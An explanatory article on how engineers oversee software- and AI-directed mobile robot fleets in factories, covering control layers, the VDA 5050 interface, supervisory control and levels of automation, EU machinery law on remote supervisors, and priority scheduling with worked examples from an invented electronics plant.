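# Engineer oversight of AI-directed robot fleets in factories: priorities, quality limits and accountability

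## How a factory robot fleet is directed, and by whom

A factory robot fleet is a group of mobile robots, mostly driverless vehicles, that carry parts and finished goods between a plant's machines and workstations. Factories increasingly use software to decide which robot does which job, and when. The engineers in charge set goals and limits, approve some decisions and step in when something goes wrong. This is called supervisory control, as opposed to steering each machine continuously. Where a decision is made in the plant's software determines whether engineers can still influence it, and how quickly.

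The worked examples use an invented electronics plant, the "example plant", and its figures are also invented. It has 20 mobile robots, three assembly lines, one inspection station, one engineer per shift, and one rework cell, where technicians repair circuit boards that failed inspection.

### The layers of control

The usual model of plant software is ISA-95, a standard for linking business systems with control systems. OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* lists five levels. Level 0 is the physical process, and level 1 is its sensors and actuators. Level 2 is automatic control, which responds in fractions of a second. Level 3 manages production on timescales from days down to seconds, and level 4 is business planning over months, weeks and days. "Real time" means a few seconds after the event at level 3, but once a day or a few hours after the shift ends at level 4.

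The manufacturing execution system (MES), which releases production orders and records what happened to each part, belongs to level 3. OPC Foundation's *Why ISA-95?* places it above the automation controls and below the business systems. The orchestrator, which assigns and sequences tasks for a plant's robots and machines, also fits at level 3 because detailed scheduling and work dispatching are level 3 functions. Below it, a fleet manager dispatches and routes one group of mobile robots, often from a single maker. The division of work between the orchestrator and the fleet manager varies by plant, and one product may do both jobs where all the robots come from the same maker.

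| Layer | What it decides about a transport | Rough pace |
|---|---|---|
| Business planning | Which products the plant makes, and by when | Months to days |
| MES | Which production order starts, and where each part goes next | Days to seconds |
| Orchestrator | Which transport comes first, and which robot or fleet takes it | Minutes to seconds |
| Fleet manager | Route, right of way, charging | Seconds |
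| Robot controller | Position, steering, lifting | Fractions of a second |
| Safety control system | Whether the robot may keep moving | Tens of milliseconds |

Suppose the example plant must deliver 1,200 motor controllers to a customer by Friday. On Monday the business planning system creates the production order, and the MES releases 240 units to line 2 for the day. At 10:14 line 2 fills a rack with 40 boards. The MES records the rack, looks up the next step, which is inspection, and requests transport from line 2 to the inspection station by 10:24. The orchestrator compares this with other open requests and assigns it to robot 9.

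The handover from fleet manager to robot is the best documented step, because a public specification, VDA 5050, covers it. This is a message format for mobile robots that the German car industry's association, VDA, develops with the machinery association VDMA. According to VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), the fleet manager holds the whole route network as a graph of points (nodes) and the stretches between them (edges), and sends each robot only the segment it needs. The "base" of that segment is the part the robot has permission to drive. The "horizon" is the planned continuation, which the fleet manager has not yet released and can still change. Robot 9's base might end at the corner of the main aisle, with the aisle and the inspection station in its horizon. If the fleet manager doesn't extend the base before robot 9 reaches the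 corner, the robot stops there.

The base cannot change. Wireless messages can get lost, so the fleet manager has to assume that the robot has already driven any part of the route the manager has released. VDA treats even cancelling an order as unreliable for the same reason. A robot that loses its connection carries on to its last released node. At 1.5 metres per second, a 30-metre base takes 20 seconds to drive, and during that time neither the orchestrator nor the engineer can count on a change of plan getting through. Shorter bases let robots be redirected sooner but make them brake more often.

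The robot sends a state message back to the fleet manager at every relevant event, and at least every 30 seconds. Faults have four levels. The robot can continue with a "warning" or "urgent" fault, such as a low battery. A "critical" fault, such as a rack that is not where it should be, stops the robot from finishing the order, but it can take another. A "fatal" fault, such as the robot losing track of its position, needs a person. The robot has seven operating modes, and the fleet manager controls it in only two, automatic and semi-automatic. Switching robot 9 to manual clears its order, so the rack then needs a new order.

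A control system separate from these layers is responsible for keeping robots from hitting people. It carries the safety functions, which are the control functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury. VDA expressly leaves safety requirements out of the specification. On a typical vehicle, a laser scanner monitors the surrounding floor, and a safety controller stops the drive when a person comes too close. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (Keith and La, 2024) gives a response time of 67 milliseconds for one common scanner. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers about 10 centimetres in that time, before braking begins. The vehicle stops without waiting for a message from the fleet manager and reports the stop afterwards in a state message. A poor schedule can therefore reduce output or spoil parts without affecting the protective stop.

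### Three kinds of orchestrator

The first design is an optimiser with rules. For every robot r and every job j, the software estimates a score c(r, j), such as the seconds the robot would need to reach and finish the job. It then looks for the assignment that minimises the sum of c(r, j) · x(r, j), where x(r, j) is 1 if robot r takes job j and 0 otherwise. Every job gets one robot, and no robot gets more than one job. Rules exclude unsuitable pairings, such as a lifting job and a robot without the right gear.

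In the example plant, robots 4 and 9 are free and two jobs are open: collecting the rack from line 2 and bringing empty trays to line 1. Robot 4 needs 40 seconds for the rack and 50 for the trays. Robot 9 needs 60 for the rack and 120 for the trays. A simple rule, "the nearest free robot takes the oldest job", sends robot 4 to the rack and leaves the trays to robot 9, for a total of 160 seconds. The optimiser sends robot 9 to the rack and robot 4 to the trays, for a total of 110. Anyone looking only at the rack would find this choice odd, since the closer robot drove away from it, but an engineer can check the choice by reading the times and the rules.

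Real problems are too large to solve by listing all the pairings. Keith and La review the methods in use, including integer programming (optimisation over whole-number choices) and genetic algorithms, which improve a pool of candidate schedules by recombining the better ones. Most of the work concerns warehouses, but in a 2024 factory study, Maurizio and colleagues tried to shorten the schedule and limit the number of vehicles under battery constraints. Keith and La report that the study's genetic algorithm beat the solution a manufacturing facility was then using. The comparison was made against the facility's data, so it is weaker evidence than a trial of the new schedule in the plant would be.

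Developers train a learned policy, usually in simulation, by rewarding good outcomes over many trial runs, until it maps the state of the fleet directly to a choice. Keith and La's review describes a case narrower than full task assignment, in which Mu and colleagues trained a policy to decide when warehouse robots should charge. Fleets traditionally use a fixed rule that sends a robot to charge when its battery is low, which can take many robots out of service just as demand surges. The learned policy beat rule-based strategies by 5% in the share of orders fulfilled, and after a long period it had far fewer orders waiting. The improvement comes from acting before a problem develops. In the example plant, such a policy might send robot 9 to charge at 60% battery because line 2 tends to fill its racks at eleven, but the engineer would have no written rule that explains the choice.

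With a language-model agent, a person states the aim in ordinary words and the model turns it into tasks. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent design in which the model receives the mission, a list of what the robots can do and a current map. The model hands some robots over to a self-running routine, such as area coverage, and for the rest proposes subtasks and the dependencies between them. A conventional program then checks that each subtask is on the list, that each place named is on the map and that the dependencies are not circular. It returns failed proposals to the model with a reason. An optimiser of the kind above, not the model, assigns the approved subtasks to robots. The system calls the model again when a task fails, when the map changes significantly or when the robots have finished.

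If the engineer at the example plant typed "get line 2's boards inspected before the break", the check would catch a subtask that sends a rack to inspection station 2, since the plant has only one station, though it would miss a subtask that is possible but unwise. Mendoza and colleagues tested their design in simulated search and rescue, where it saved 98% of civilians, against 89% for the strongest alternative, and processed a sixth as much text. They used no physical robots, and rescuing people from a burning city is very different from running an electronics line. The division of labour still carries over to a factory. A "language-model agent" can be a model that interprets the request while ordinary optimisation makes the assignment, so an engineer should know whether the plant has bought that or a model that also makes the assignment.

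### Several makers' robots on one floor

Few makers supply every type of robot a plant needs, so fleets from different makers share aisles. Under the VDA 5050 specification, one central fleet manager sends orders to all the robots, regardless of who built them. The specification standardises the messages but not the traffic logic, including routing, prioritisation and deadlock handling, so two plants that conform to it can still resolve the same conflict in opposite ways.

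The alternative is federated coordination, in which each fleet keeps its own manager and the managers settle conflicts with each other. *Vda5050*, a forum thread begun in 2021, compares the two approaches. The user Achllle asked how the VDA 5050 format compared with RMF, open-source software for coordinating mixed fleets. An RMF developer, mxgrey, replied that RMF has no master control. A shared schedule collects each fleet's forecast of where its robots will be, checks the forecasts for collisions and notifies the fleets concerned, which then negotiate directly. Achllle objected that RMF would also stop working if its core went down. mxgrey answered that whether a component has a backup is a separate question from whether it dictates routes, adding that the core does not dictate routes and that standby copies were in preparation.

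They also disagreed about robots that plan their own paths. According to mxgrey, VDA 5050 left such robots to themselves and prescribed no solution when two of them met head-on in a bottleneck. Achllle thought the base and horizon already dealt with this. Later changes to the standard support mxgrey's view. VDA (2026) presented version 3.0, released in April 2026, as the first to take account of the key characteristics of freely navigating robots. The central system can now define zones that are closed, one-way or open only on request. The robots plan their own routes within those rules and can share the routes with the central system.

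For example, robots from two makers might approach each other from opposite ends of a narrow aisle between line 3 and the rework cell. Under central coordination, robots need permission to enter the aisle, so the fleet manager admits one and the other waits. Under federated coordination, the two fleet managers receive notice of the conflict and negotiate which robot waits. An engineer who wants boards for rework to go first changes one setting in a central system, but in a federated system has to add the preference to both managers or to the rules for their negotiation.

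ISO 21423, an international standard for the federated approach, was being balloted in June 2026. InOrbit (2026), which supplies orchestration software, described it then as a common framework through which robots, fleet managers and business systems from different vendors communicate, with several fleet managers side by side. InOrbit has an interest in the standard, since its chief executive helped write it and the company sells this architecture. The standard appears to have been published since then, as the British standards body now sells it under the title *Robotics. Industrial mobile robots. Communications and interoperability* (BSI, 2026).

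### The people

Job titles vary, but the decisions divide roughly like this:

- The production planner decides what the plant makes in which week or shift, and which order gives way when capacity runs short.
- The manufacturing engineer decides how the plant makes the product: the steps, their sequence and the stations.
- The quality engineer decides which tests a part must pass and what happens to parts that fail.
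- The controls engineer decides how machines, robots and software connect, and how they respond to faults.
- The safety engineer decides which hazards need a safety function and what that function must do.
- The shift supervisor decides who works where during the shift, and deals with what the plan did not foresee.
- The system integrator, usually an outside firm, decides how to fit robots and software from several makers together on the site, work for which A3, the American automation association, publishes a safety standard.

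They exert much of their influence before the robots receive their first order. VDA describes a set-up phase in which the company running the fleet enters the routes, makes some of them one-way, closes others to certain robots, and fixes the charging stations and waiting positions. Every later assignment must fit that layout. VDA does not allocate responsibility among the operating company, the integrator, the robot makers and the supplier of the fleet manager, so their contracts must do so. At three in the morning most of the people on the list are at home, and the one engineer on shift in the example plant works within limits that colleagues set, sometimes months earlier.

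### How common this is in factories

Fleet management software is an ordinary commercial product. Keith and La describe MiRFleet, which coordinates up to 100 robots and lets users with basic programming skills manage the fleet's priorities. Their familiar example of robots at work, Amazon's Kiva vehicles, comes from warehouses.

Claims about the scale of orchestrators that direct several makers' fleets come from suppliers. InOrbit (2026) said in February 2026 that its platform had managed thousands of robots. It was not counting factories, and managing a robot can mean monitoring it without choosing its tasks. In June the company ran a live demonstration with seven other robotics firms at a trade show in Chicago. Such a demonstration can show that robots of different makes will accept missions from one system, but not how the system copes with months of flat batteries, late parts and blocked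 aisles. NVIDIA offers a blueprint that connects a fleet manager to simulated robots through VDA 5050.

Version 3.0 of VDA 5050 is too new to have much of a track record. When it was released, a VDMA representative was keen to see how it would perform in specific applications. Language-model agents have even less of a track record. At the Chicago event, InOrbit showed an assistant that starts robot missions from spoken or written requests, but the announcement included no measurements of the assistant's performance.

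## Supervisory control: what the person in charge can see and do

The engineer on shift directs the robots through software, whether an optimiser, a learned policy or a language model assigns the jobs. Researchers developed the main ideas for this kind of control in work on aircraft, power stations and undersea vehicles, long before factories had robot fleets. The term "supervisory control" is based on an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the manager gets a summary of the results.

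*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, one or more people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, actuators and the surroundings. This means that the computer measures the results of its actions and corrects them without waiting for the person. The broad sense also includes a computer that turns a command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. The report came out of a two-day workshop of nine experts, so it records expert judgement and contains no measurements from robot factories.

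Suppose robot 9 arrives at line 2 and finds no rack. An orchestrator that receives the fault message and gives robot 9 another job has closed a loop. An assistant that only turns a typed sentence into transport orders fits just the broad definition of supervisory control, and the missing rack is not dealt with until a person notices it. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that the two can look the same to the supervisor, who sees everything through the computer in either case.

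### The five functions on one shift

Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. In *Automation*, Sheridan called the instructing step "programming" and made diagnosing a separate function. A summary of his 2021 work, *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, uses the term "teaching" for the instructing step.

The afternoon shift at the example plant runs from 14:00 to 22:00. Line 2 will fill six racks of boards and lines 1 and 3 will fill four each. The inspection station needs 40 minutes per rack, so 14 racks would take 560 minutes, and the shift has 480. When planning the shift, the engineer must therefore choose two racks to wait. The engineer picks two from line 3, because line 2's boards belong to the order due on Friday.

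In teaching, the engineer puts the plan into a form the orchestrator can use. The engineer marks two racks from line 3 for the next day and limits the queue at the inspection station to two racks, to keep the aisle beside it clear. The orchestrator has the instructions but not the reasons for them. If line 3 breaks down after filling only two racks, the orchestrator will hold both back, and the station will stand idle for 80 minutes when it could have inspected them.

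Monitoring includes small adjustments made while automatic control continues. At 16:30 inspection is running slowly and robots are waiting in the main aisle with full racks, so the engineer raises the limit from two racks to three, without stopping any robot or reassigning any job. Knowing what to look at is harder. Twenty robots that each send a state message at least every 30 seconds produce at least 19,200 messages in a shift, so the engineer has to rely on a summary display. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted such a display to give only the information needed for a decision, draw attention to failures, and suggest actions or show their likely results.

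At 17:05 robot 9 loses track of its position in the main aisle while carrying a line 2 rack. The engineer now intervenes, interrupting the automatic loop, and first checks whether the scanner has failed or something is hiding the walls the robot uses to locate itself. The engineer then closes the aisle to other robots, switches robot 9 to manual, sends a technician to drive it aside and requests a new transport for the rack.

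The engineer learns later, from the week's log. It shows four such losses of position, three of them on the same stretch of aisle, on days when delivery pallets stood against the wall. The engineer has the pallets moved and can rely on that aisle in next week's plan. Monitoring leads to adjustments within seconds or minutes, but what the engineer learns may take weeks to reach a plan. In a real plant, the cycle also involves several people. A night engineer may clear the same aisle three times without meeting the colleague who decides where pallets go, so nobody learns from the stops.

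How closely an engineer monitors a system depends on how trustworthy it seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, a supervisor with too little trust spends time checking low-level functions and may end up doing the job by hand. Operators can also trust a system too much. In an experiment by Wood (1982), which Sheridan and Hennessy cited, fairly inexperienced operators who were offered a computer algorithm for a task might choose it even though readily available evidence showed that they did the task better and faster themselves.

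### Neighbouring arrangements

Under supervisory control, a robot can keep working if the person in charge leaves for ten minutes. It finishes its job and takes the next one until it meets an exception, a situation that neither the robot nor the orchestrator can resolve. Under manual control, a worker steers the robot with a hand-held unit, and the robot stands still without the worker. Remote driving adds a camera and a radio link, but the person still steers continuously.

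In passive monitoring, the person's absence does not affect the work. A customer who tracks an order online can see that a rack is late but cannot do anything about it. An engineer whose login shows the whole fleet but does not allow any changes is in the same position, whatever their job title.

Supervisory control most closely resembles managing people. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter, compares it to working through a "talented assistant" and treats monitoring as the main task, because the operator must judge the state of the system before deciding whether to help. The comparison has limits on a factory floor. A forklift driver who finds the inspection station closed will phone someone or put the rack in a dry place out of the way, but an orchestrator does this only if its rules or training cover the case. The driver, unlike the orchestrator, can also answer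 for the choice afterwards. Sheridan listed the diffusion and abandonment of responsibility among the ways automation can alienate the people who work with it.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulators. Their report is the source of a ten-level scale, which later authors usually give in roughly this form:

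| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes and carries out every decision |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
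| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person |

For a busy engineer, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because it changes what happens when the engineer doesn't respond. Suppose the orchestrator proposes sending robot 9 to line 2 while the engineer is on the phone. At level 5, the robot waits for approval, but at level 6 it sets off after a 30-second veto period unless the engineer objects.

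Lists of this kind spread well beyond undersea work. A human factors design standard of the US aviation regulator, the FAA's *Automation* (2003), includes one. But the ten levels mainly describe choosing and acting, and a system also has to gather information and interpret it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a system's work into four stages, each with its own degree of automation. The stages are information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. The example plant's orchestrator might grade like this:

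| Stage | What happens to a rack from line 2 | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Robots report position and battery; a worker scans the rack's label | High, with one manual step |
| Information analysis | The software estimates travel times and the queue at inspection | High |
| Decision selection | The software assigns routine transports itself, but waits for approval before sending a rack to rework | Level 7 for routine transports, level 5 for rework |
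| Action implementation | The robot drives itself; a technician lifts the boards into the tester | High for driving, manual for loading |

A supplier could call this plant "level 7" and be right about most of its transports, but that number would not show the approval for rework, the two manual steps, or where errors enter. Suppose the worker scans the wrong label, so the screen shows a good rack as having failed inspection. The orchestrator proposes rework and the engineer approves it. The error entered during information acquisition, and the engineer's level 5 approval did not catch it because the engineer judged the proposal by the same wrong data that produced it. A fresh scan at the rework cell would help, but a second approval from the same screen would not.

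Parasuraman and colleagues proposed the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They argued that automation changes what people do as well as relieving them of work. Designers should therefore first consider its effects on people, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then factors such as reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The model is a design framework, so it gives no results for robot fleets.

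Critics of such scales object that a single line from manual to automatic wrongly implies that the person loses whatever control the computer gains. They are right about the example plant, where an orchestrator could assign every job itself and still show the engineer its plan for the next hour, with a simple way to change any item. That engineer would have more influence than one at level 5 who gets 200 approval requests in a shift, one every 2.4 minutes, with no view of the queue. Critics also complain that the scales divide tasks between person and computer and are little help with work the two do together, as when an engineer corrects an estimated repair time and the orchestrator replans around it.

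Defenders reply that nobody meant the scales as rigid design rules, and that designers need some way to set out which functions a person keeps or shares. That is fair, but the four stages meet only part of the objection, because they show where the automation is but not how easily the engineer can change the outcome. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, sharpened the distinctions between these concepts. Allocation authority, the power to decide whether the person or the computer performs a function, is separate from the level of automation. For a plant that is buying an orchestrator, the scale works better as a list of questions for the supplier than as a rating. A good first question is what happens if the engineer does not respond.

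### The supervisor in EU machinery law

From January 2027, "supervisor" will also have a legal meaning in the EU, and a much narrower one. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for the design and construction of machinery. Its Annex III defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, which is mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work in its travel and working area without an operator's permanent interaction. A person who guides a machine by remote control counts as a driver instead.

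The supervisory function is remote, "non permanent" surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders. Under section 3.2.4 of the annex, the function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. It may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. While active, the function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving, and must warn of dangerous or unforeseen situations that call for intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

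The 2006 Machinery Directive contained none of this. Belingard and Boy (2023), in *Machinery*, set the old and new texts side by side and left the old column blank for both definitions and for section 3.2.4.

In Sheridan's terms, the legal function covers monitoring and a small part of intervening. The engineer who sets production goals does something else:

| | Supervisor under the Regulation | Engineer who sets production goals |
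|---|---|---|
| Concern | Whether the machine is moving and standing safely | Which work comes first, and within what limits |
| Remote actions | Stop, start, move to safety | Change goals, limits and job order |
| Sight of the machine | Necessary for each of these actions | No rule in section 3.2.4 |
| Origin of the role | EU law on machine design | The plant's own organisation |

One person can hold both roles, as the engineer on shift in the example plant does. If robot 9 stops behind a fallen box, the engineer, acting as supervisor, may restart it only after seeing the aisle. Acting as production engineer, the same person can assign the next rack to robot 4 without a view of the floor.

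That separation is an interpretation, because Section 3.2.4 limits the supervisory function without mentioning production orders. The natural reading is that orders sent to a robot through the fleet manager fall outside that function, since otherwise nobody could redirect a fleet from a desk. But a "pause" button in the fleet manager has much the same effect as a remote stop, and it is unclear from the text whether the sight condition applies to it. A manufacturer that puts both kinds of command on one screen would be wise to keep them separate.

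### "Where relevant"

Section 3.2.4 requires a supervisory function only "where relevant", a term the European Union text does not define. CEMA, which represents European makers of farm machinery, describes the new rule as "the possibility to have a supervisor". Manufacturers have an interest in a reading that leaves them the choice. One could also argue for a stricter reading, in which the function is relevant whenever a remote person could prevent harm that the machine cannot prevent by itself. In practice, the answer would probably depend on the manufacturer's risk assessment, which already determines under the Regulation whether a machine needs an enclosed zone, devices that detect people and obstacles, or both.

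Lawmakers may have loosened the rule after it was first proposed. SBS's *Regulation on machinery products* (2024), a set of slides on the earlier proposal, lists a "mandatory supervisory control function", but a bullet point on a slide is weak evidence of what the proposal required.

The European Commission is preparing a legally non-binding guide to the Regulation. According to the minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2025), the Commission confirmed that the guide would clarify the law through examples and best practices without going beyond it. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2026), which drafts the guide, was still due to cover autonomous mobile machinery after overhead power lines. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by the compliance software seller IBF Solutions, reported in November 2026 that four chapters had been published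 and that work on the notes about autonomous mobile machines was continuing.

### A night shift with nobody on the floor

Section 3.2.4 defines the supervisor's function as remote and allows indirect sight, so the supervisor doesn't have to stand near the robots. An engineer in a control room with working cameras over every aisle fits the section's wording.

Supervision is harder for an engineer at home with a phone. If robot 9 stops at 02:40 and the phone shows an alert but no picture, the function must not allow a restart, so the rack waits until someone can see the aisle. The orchestrator can still send other robots to other jobs if nothing else prevents them from operating.

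If everyone has gone home and nobody receives the alerts, whether a robot may operate depends on what "active" means. The function could count as active as long as it is switched on and connected. The words "non permanent" support this reading, since they allow for gaps in surveillance. But the information has to alert a supervisor, and an alert that nobody will read before morning hardly does that. The text sets no maximum gap, so it does not distinguish ten minutes from eight hours. If the function is not relevant to a particular robot, the ban on operating without it presumably does not apply, though the Regulation does not say so explicitly.

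Protection against collisions does not depend on the supervisor. The Regulation requires the machine's control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving orders. In the established vocabulary for driverless trucks, as quoted by the Belgian technology centre Sirris, the safety of such a truck's operation likewise "does not depend on an operator". ISO (2026) has a draft revision of the safety standard for these vehicles.

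### One person, 20 robots and a wall of cameras

Section 3.2.4 sets no maximum number of robots per supervisor, and the law does not address how many pictures one person can pay attention to. The law does require the supervisor to see the particular machine before acting on it. Remote controls must also clearly identify the machine they control. This matters with 20 identical robots, because an engineer who looks at robot 9's aisle and then presses robot 6's button has checked the wrong robot.

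The phrase "complete and accurate view" could mean that the supervisor must be able to call up a complete and accurate view of any one robot, or that they must see all 20 robots this way at once. The first meaning fits better because the surveillance need not be permanent. Under that reading, one person with switchable cameras could supervise the whole fleet.

The wording is harder to apply to a restart after a fire alarm. If all 20 robots have stopped, the engineer may want to use the fleet software's "restart all" button. Starting a robot requires sight of its movement and working area, so the engineer would be allowed to use the button only if they could see all 20 areas. If the cameras show one area at a time and each check takes 30 seconds, restarting the fleet takes ten minutes.

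Read literally, the sight condition also covers stopping. If the camera over the main aisle fails while robot 9 is weaving from side to side, the function would not be allowed to let the engineer stop it remotely, although stopping is usually the safest thing to do. A stop can also cause harm, for instance by leaving a robot across an emergency exit, which may be why the drafters did not exempt it. The robot's own protective stop would still work, but the text does not clearly permit a manufacturer to offer a remote stop that works without a picture.

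## Priorities: how an engineer's instruction becomes a robot's task

Much of what the engineer on shift tells the orchestrator has nothing to do with stopping or starting a robot. It concerns which work should come first. A priority is a statement of which work matters more, and the orchestrator may trade it against other aims, such as short journeys and charged batteries. People on the floor also use the word for other instructions, which the software handles differently:

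| What the engineer enters | What it is | What the orchestrator may still do |
|---|---|---|
| "Line 2's racks matter five times as much as line 3's" | Priority | Move a line 3 rack first if line 2 loses little by it |
| "This rack is due at inspection by 10:24" | Due date | Deliver late, at whatever cost the plant attaches to lateness |
| "Never more than two racks in the inspection queue" | Hard constraint | Choose among the plans that obey it |
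| "Robot 9 takes this rack" | Order to a particular robot | Choose the route and the moment |

A due date sets only when a task should be finished, and a priority sets only how much a delay matters. Assigning a particular robot to speed up a rack can instead delay it. If an engineer chooses robot 9 when it is at the far end of the hall with a low battery, the rack will arrive later than if the orchestrator had sent robot 4.

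A priority's effect on robots' tasks depends on whether the planning model makes it the objective, treats it as a limit or leaves it out. *Robotic warehousing operations* (Barnhart, Jacquillat and Schmid, 2024), a collaboration with Amazon Robotics, models robots that bring shelves to human pickers. The objective is to maximize the number of items picked over a 15-minute planning period. The model limits pickers' workload to four open orders per workstation, and it limits congestion by capping how many shelves can cross an intersection at once. It does not include order deadlines, so a manager who wanted one customer's order sooner would have no number to change.

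### Weighted lateness and strict ranking

An optimiser commonly minimises the sum of w × T over all jobs, where w is a job's weight and T is its lateness. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) gives the usual definition, T = max(0, C − d), where C is the job's finish time and d is its due time. (Scheduling textbooks call T "tardiness" and use "lateness" for C − d, which can be negative.) An early job scores zero, so finishing one job early doesn't offset finishing another late. If two jobs have weights of 5 and 1, one minute of lateness on the first adds as much to the sum as five minutes on the second.

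The alternative is strict ranking, in which the software sorts jobs into classes and takes one from a lower class only when none from a higher class is waiting.

The two methods can order even a two-job queue differently. In the example plant, one robot is free and two 10-minute jobs are waiting. The rush job is due in 30 minutes and has a weight of 5. The standard job is due in 10 minutes and has a weight of 1.

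| Sequence | Rush job finishes | Standard job finishes | Weighted lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush first (strict ranking) | After 10 minutes, 20 early | After 20 minutes, 10 late | 5 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Standard first | After 20 minutes, 10 early | After 10 minutes, on time | 5 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 0 |

Strict ranking makes the standard job late without helping the rush job, which had time to spare. Minimising weighted lateness keeps both jobs on time by running the standard job first, but the optimiser doesn't always choose that order. If the rush job were due in 18 minutes, running it second would make it 2 minutes late, for a weighted lateness of 10, and the two sequences would tie. If it were due any earlier, the rush job would go first.

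The better plan relies on estimates, which is still a good argument for strict ranking. Suppose a blocked aisle stretches the standard job from 10 minutes to 25. If the standard job went first, it would finish 15 minutes late and the rush job 5 minutes late, which counts as 25, for a total of 15 + 25 = 40. If the rush job went first, only the standard job would be late, by 25 minutes, for a total of 25. An engineer can also predict the order of jobs under a strict ranking without a computer, which helps when someone phones to ask why a rack hasn't moved.

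Semiconductor plants use strict ranking for their most urgent work. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) describes a hierarchy of rules, which it calls typical in the industry, that puts "super-hot" lots of wafers ahead of "hot" lots. In its simulations, the best rule depended on how performance was measured. Among the rules compared on one set of plant models, the critical ratio, which compares the time left before the due date with the work remaining, gave the least lateness, but taking lots in order of arrival completed slightly more wafers.

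### Starvation, and weights that grow

Weighted lateness works worse once the plant has fallen behind. Suppose every job in the queue is already late, each takes 10 minutes, and a new rush job arrives every 10 minutes. When the robot becomes free, making the rush job wait would add 50 points, while making the standard job wait would add only 10, so the optimiser schedules the rush job. Ten minutes later another rush job has arrived and the numbers are the same, so the standard job never runs. Strict ranking also causes this problem, known as starvation, even if no job is late yet.

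The standard job's long wait doesn't raise its priority, because its penalty grows by 1 point per minute whether it is three minutes late or three hours late.

The usual remedy is ageing, in which a job's weight grows while it waits. If the standard job starts at 1 and gains 0.1 per minute, after 40 minutes it reaches 5, the weight of a new rush job. If rush jobs age at the same rate, those that arrive during the first 40 minutes stay ahead of the standard job, but all later ones rank below it, so it still gets its turn.

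Ageing doesn't add capacity. Rush jobs already fill the robot's time in this example, so each standard job that runs delays every later rush job by 10 minutes. In effect, the engineer who sets the growth rate decides how to divide the delay between standard and rush jobs. At 0.02 per minute, the standard job would have to wait 200 minutes, most of the morning, for its priority to match a rush job's.

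The way the software measures lateness can also hide starvation. If it counts lateness only when a job finishes, a job that never runs is never counted as late. *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling* (2026) avoids this by treating an unfinished job as if it finished at the end of the period. A transport due at 17:00 and still waiting when the example plant's shift ends at 22:00 would then count as 300 minutes late instead of zero. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* also includes unfinished lots, and measures them against the due date of their current step. Both rules are precautions built into simulations, not recorded cases of starvation in a factory.

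### When every job is urgent

For a given set of due dates, only the ratios between weights affect the sequence of jobs. If the engineers on line 1, line 3 and the rework cell notice that line 2's racks go first and also start giving their own jobs a weight of 5, the orchestrator returns to the schedule it produced when every job had a weight of 1. Line 2's engineers will then naturally ask for a 10. Under strict ranking, the same pressure produces a new top class. The "super-hot" class above "hot" could have arisen this way, though a semiconductor plant may have good reasons for two levels of urgency.

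Inflated weights also increase empty driving, because the orchestrator balances lateness against other penalties. Suppose it adds a penalty of 1 point for every 50 metres a robot drives empty. Saving a job from being 2 minutes late is worth 2 points at a weight of 1, which justifies 100 metres of empty driving. At a weight of 5, it justifies 500 metres. When every job is marked urgent, the robots drive further, drain their batteries sooner and crowd the aisles, and no department gets better service relative to the others.

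This follows from the arithmetic, and the same thing happens when people mark every e-mail as important. Measurements from robot fleets seem to be lacking, so it is hard to tell how quickly priority inflation sets in or how much it harms a real plant.

A plant could limit how many jobs each department can mark as urgent, for example to three per shift. It could also calculate priority weights from data. *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling* sets each weight to the job's workload divided by the average workload, so nobody can raise a weight just by asking. But this formula favors long jobs, which aren't necessarily important. If people set the weights, the plant also has to decide who may change them.

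### Schedules that change too often

Orchestrators rarely schedule from scratch. Pinedo (2020) points out in *Scheduling in Practice* that the real problem is often rescheduling, because a plan already exists when a rush job arrives or someone changes a priority. He calls a schedule robust if it needs no major changes after such a disturbance, and treats robustness as an aim alongside the standard objectives.

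Frequently reassigning robots can waste more time than it saves. If two jobs lie in opposite directions from robot 9 and score almost the same, a small change in one estimate can reverse the optimiser's choice. Each reversal is an improvement by the optimiser's current figures, but the robot loses time turning back. If it has driven towards the first job for 30 seconds at 1.5 metres per second, it has travelled 45 metres and needs another 30 seconds to return to where it started. People lose time too, for example when a technician clears a bench for a rack that then goes somewhere else.

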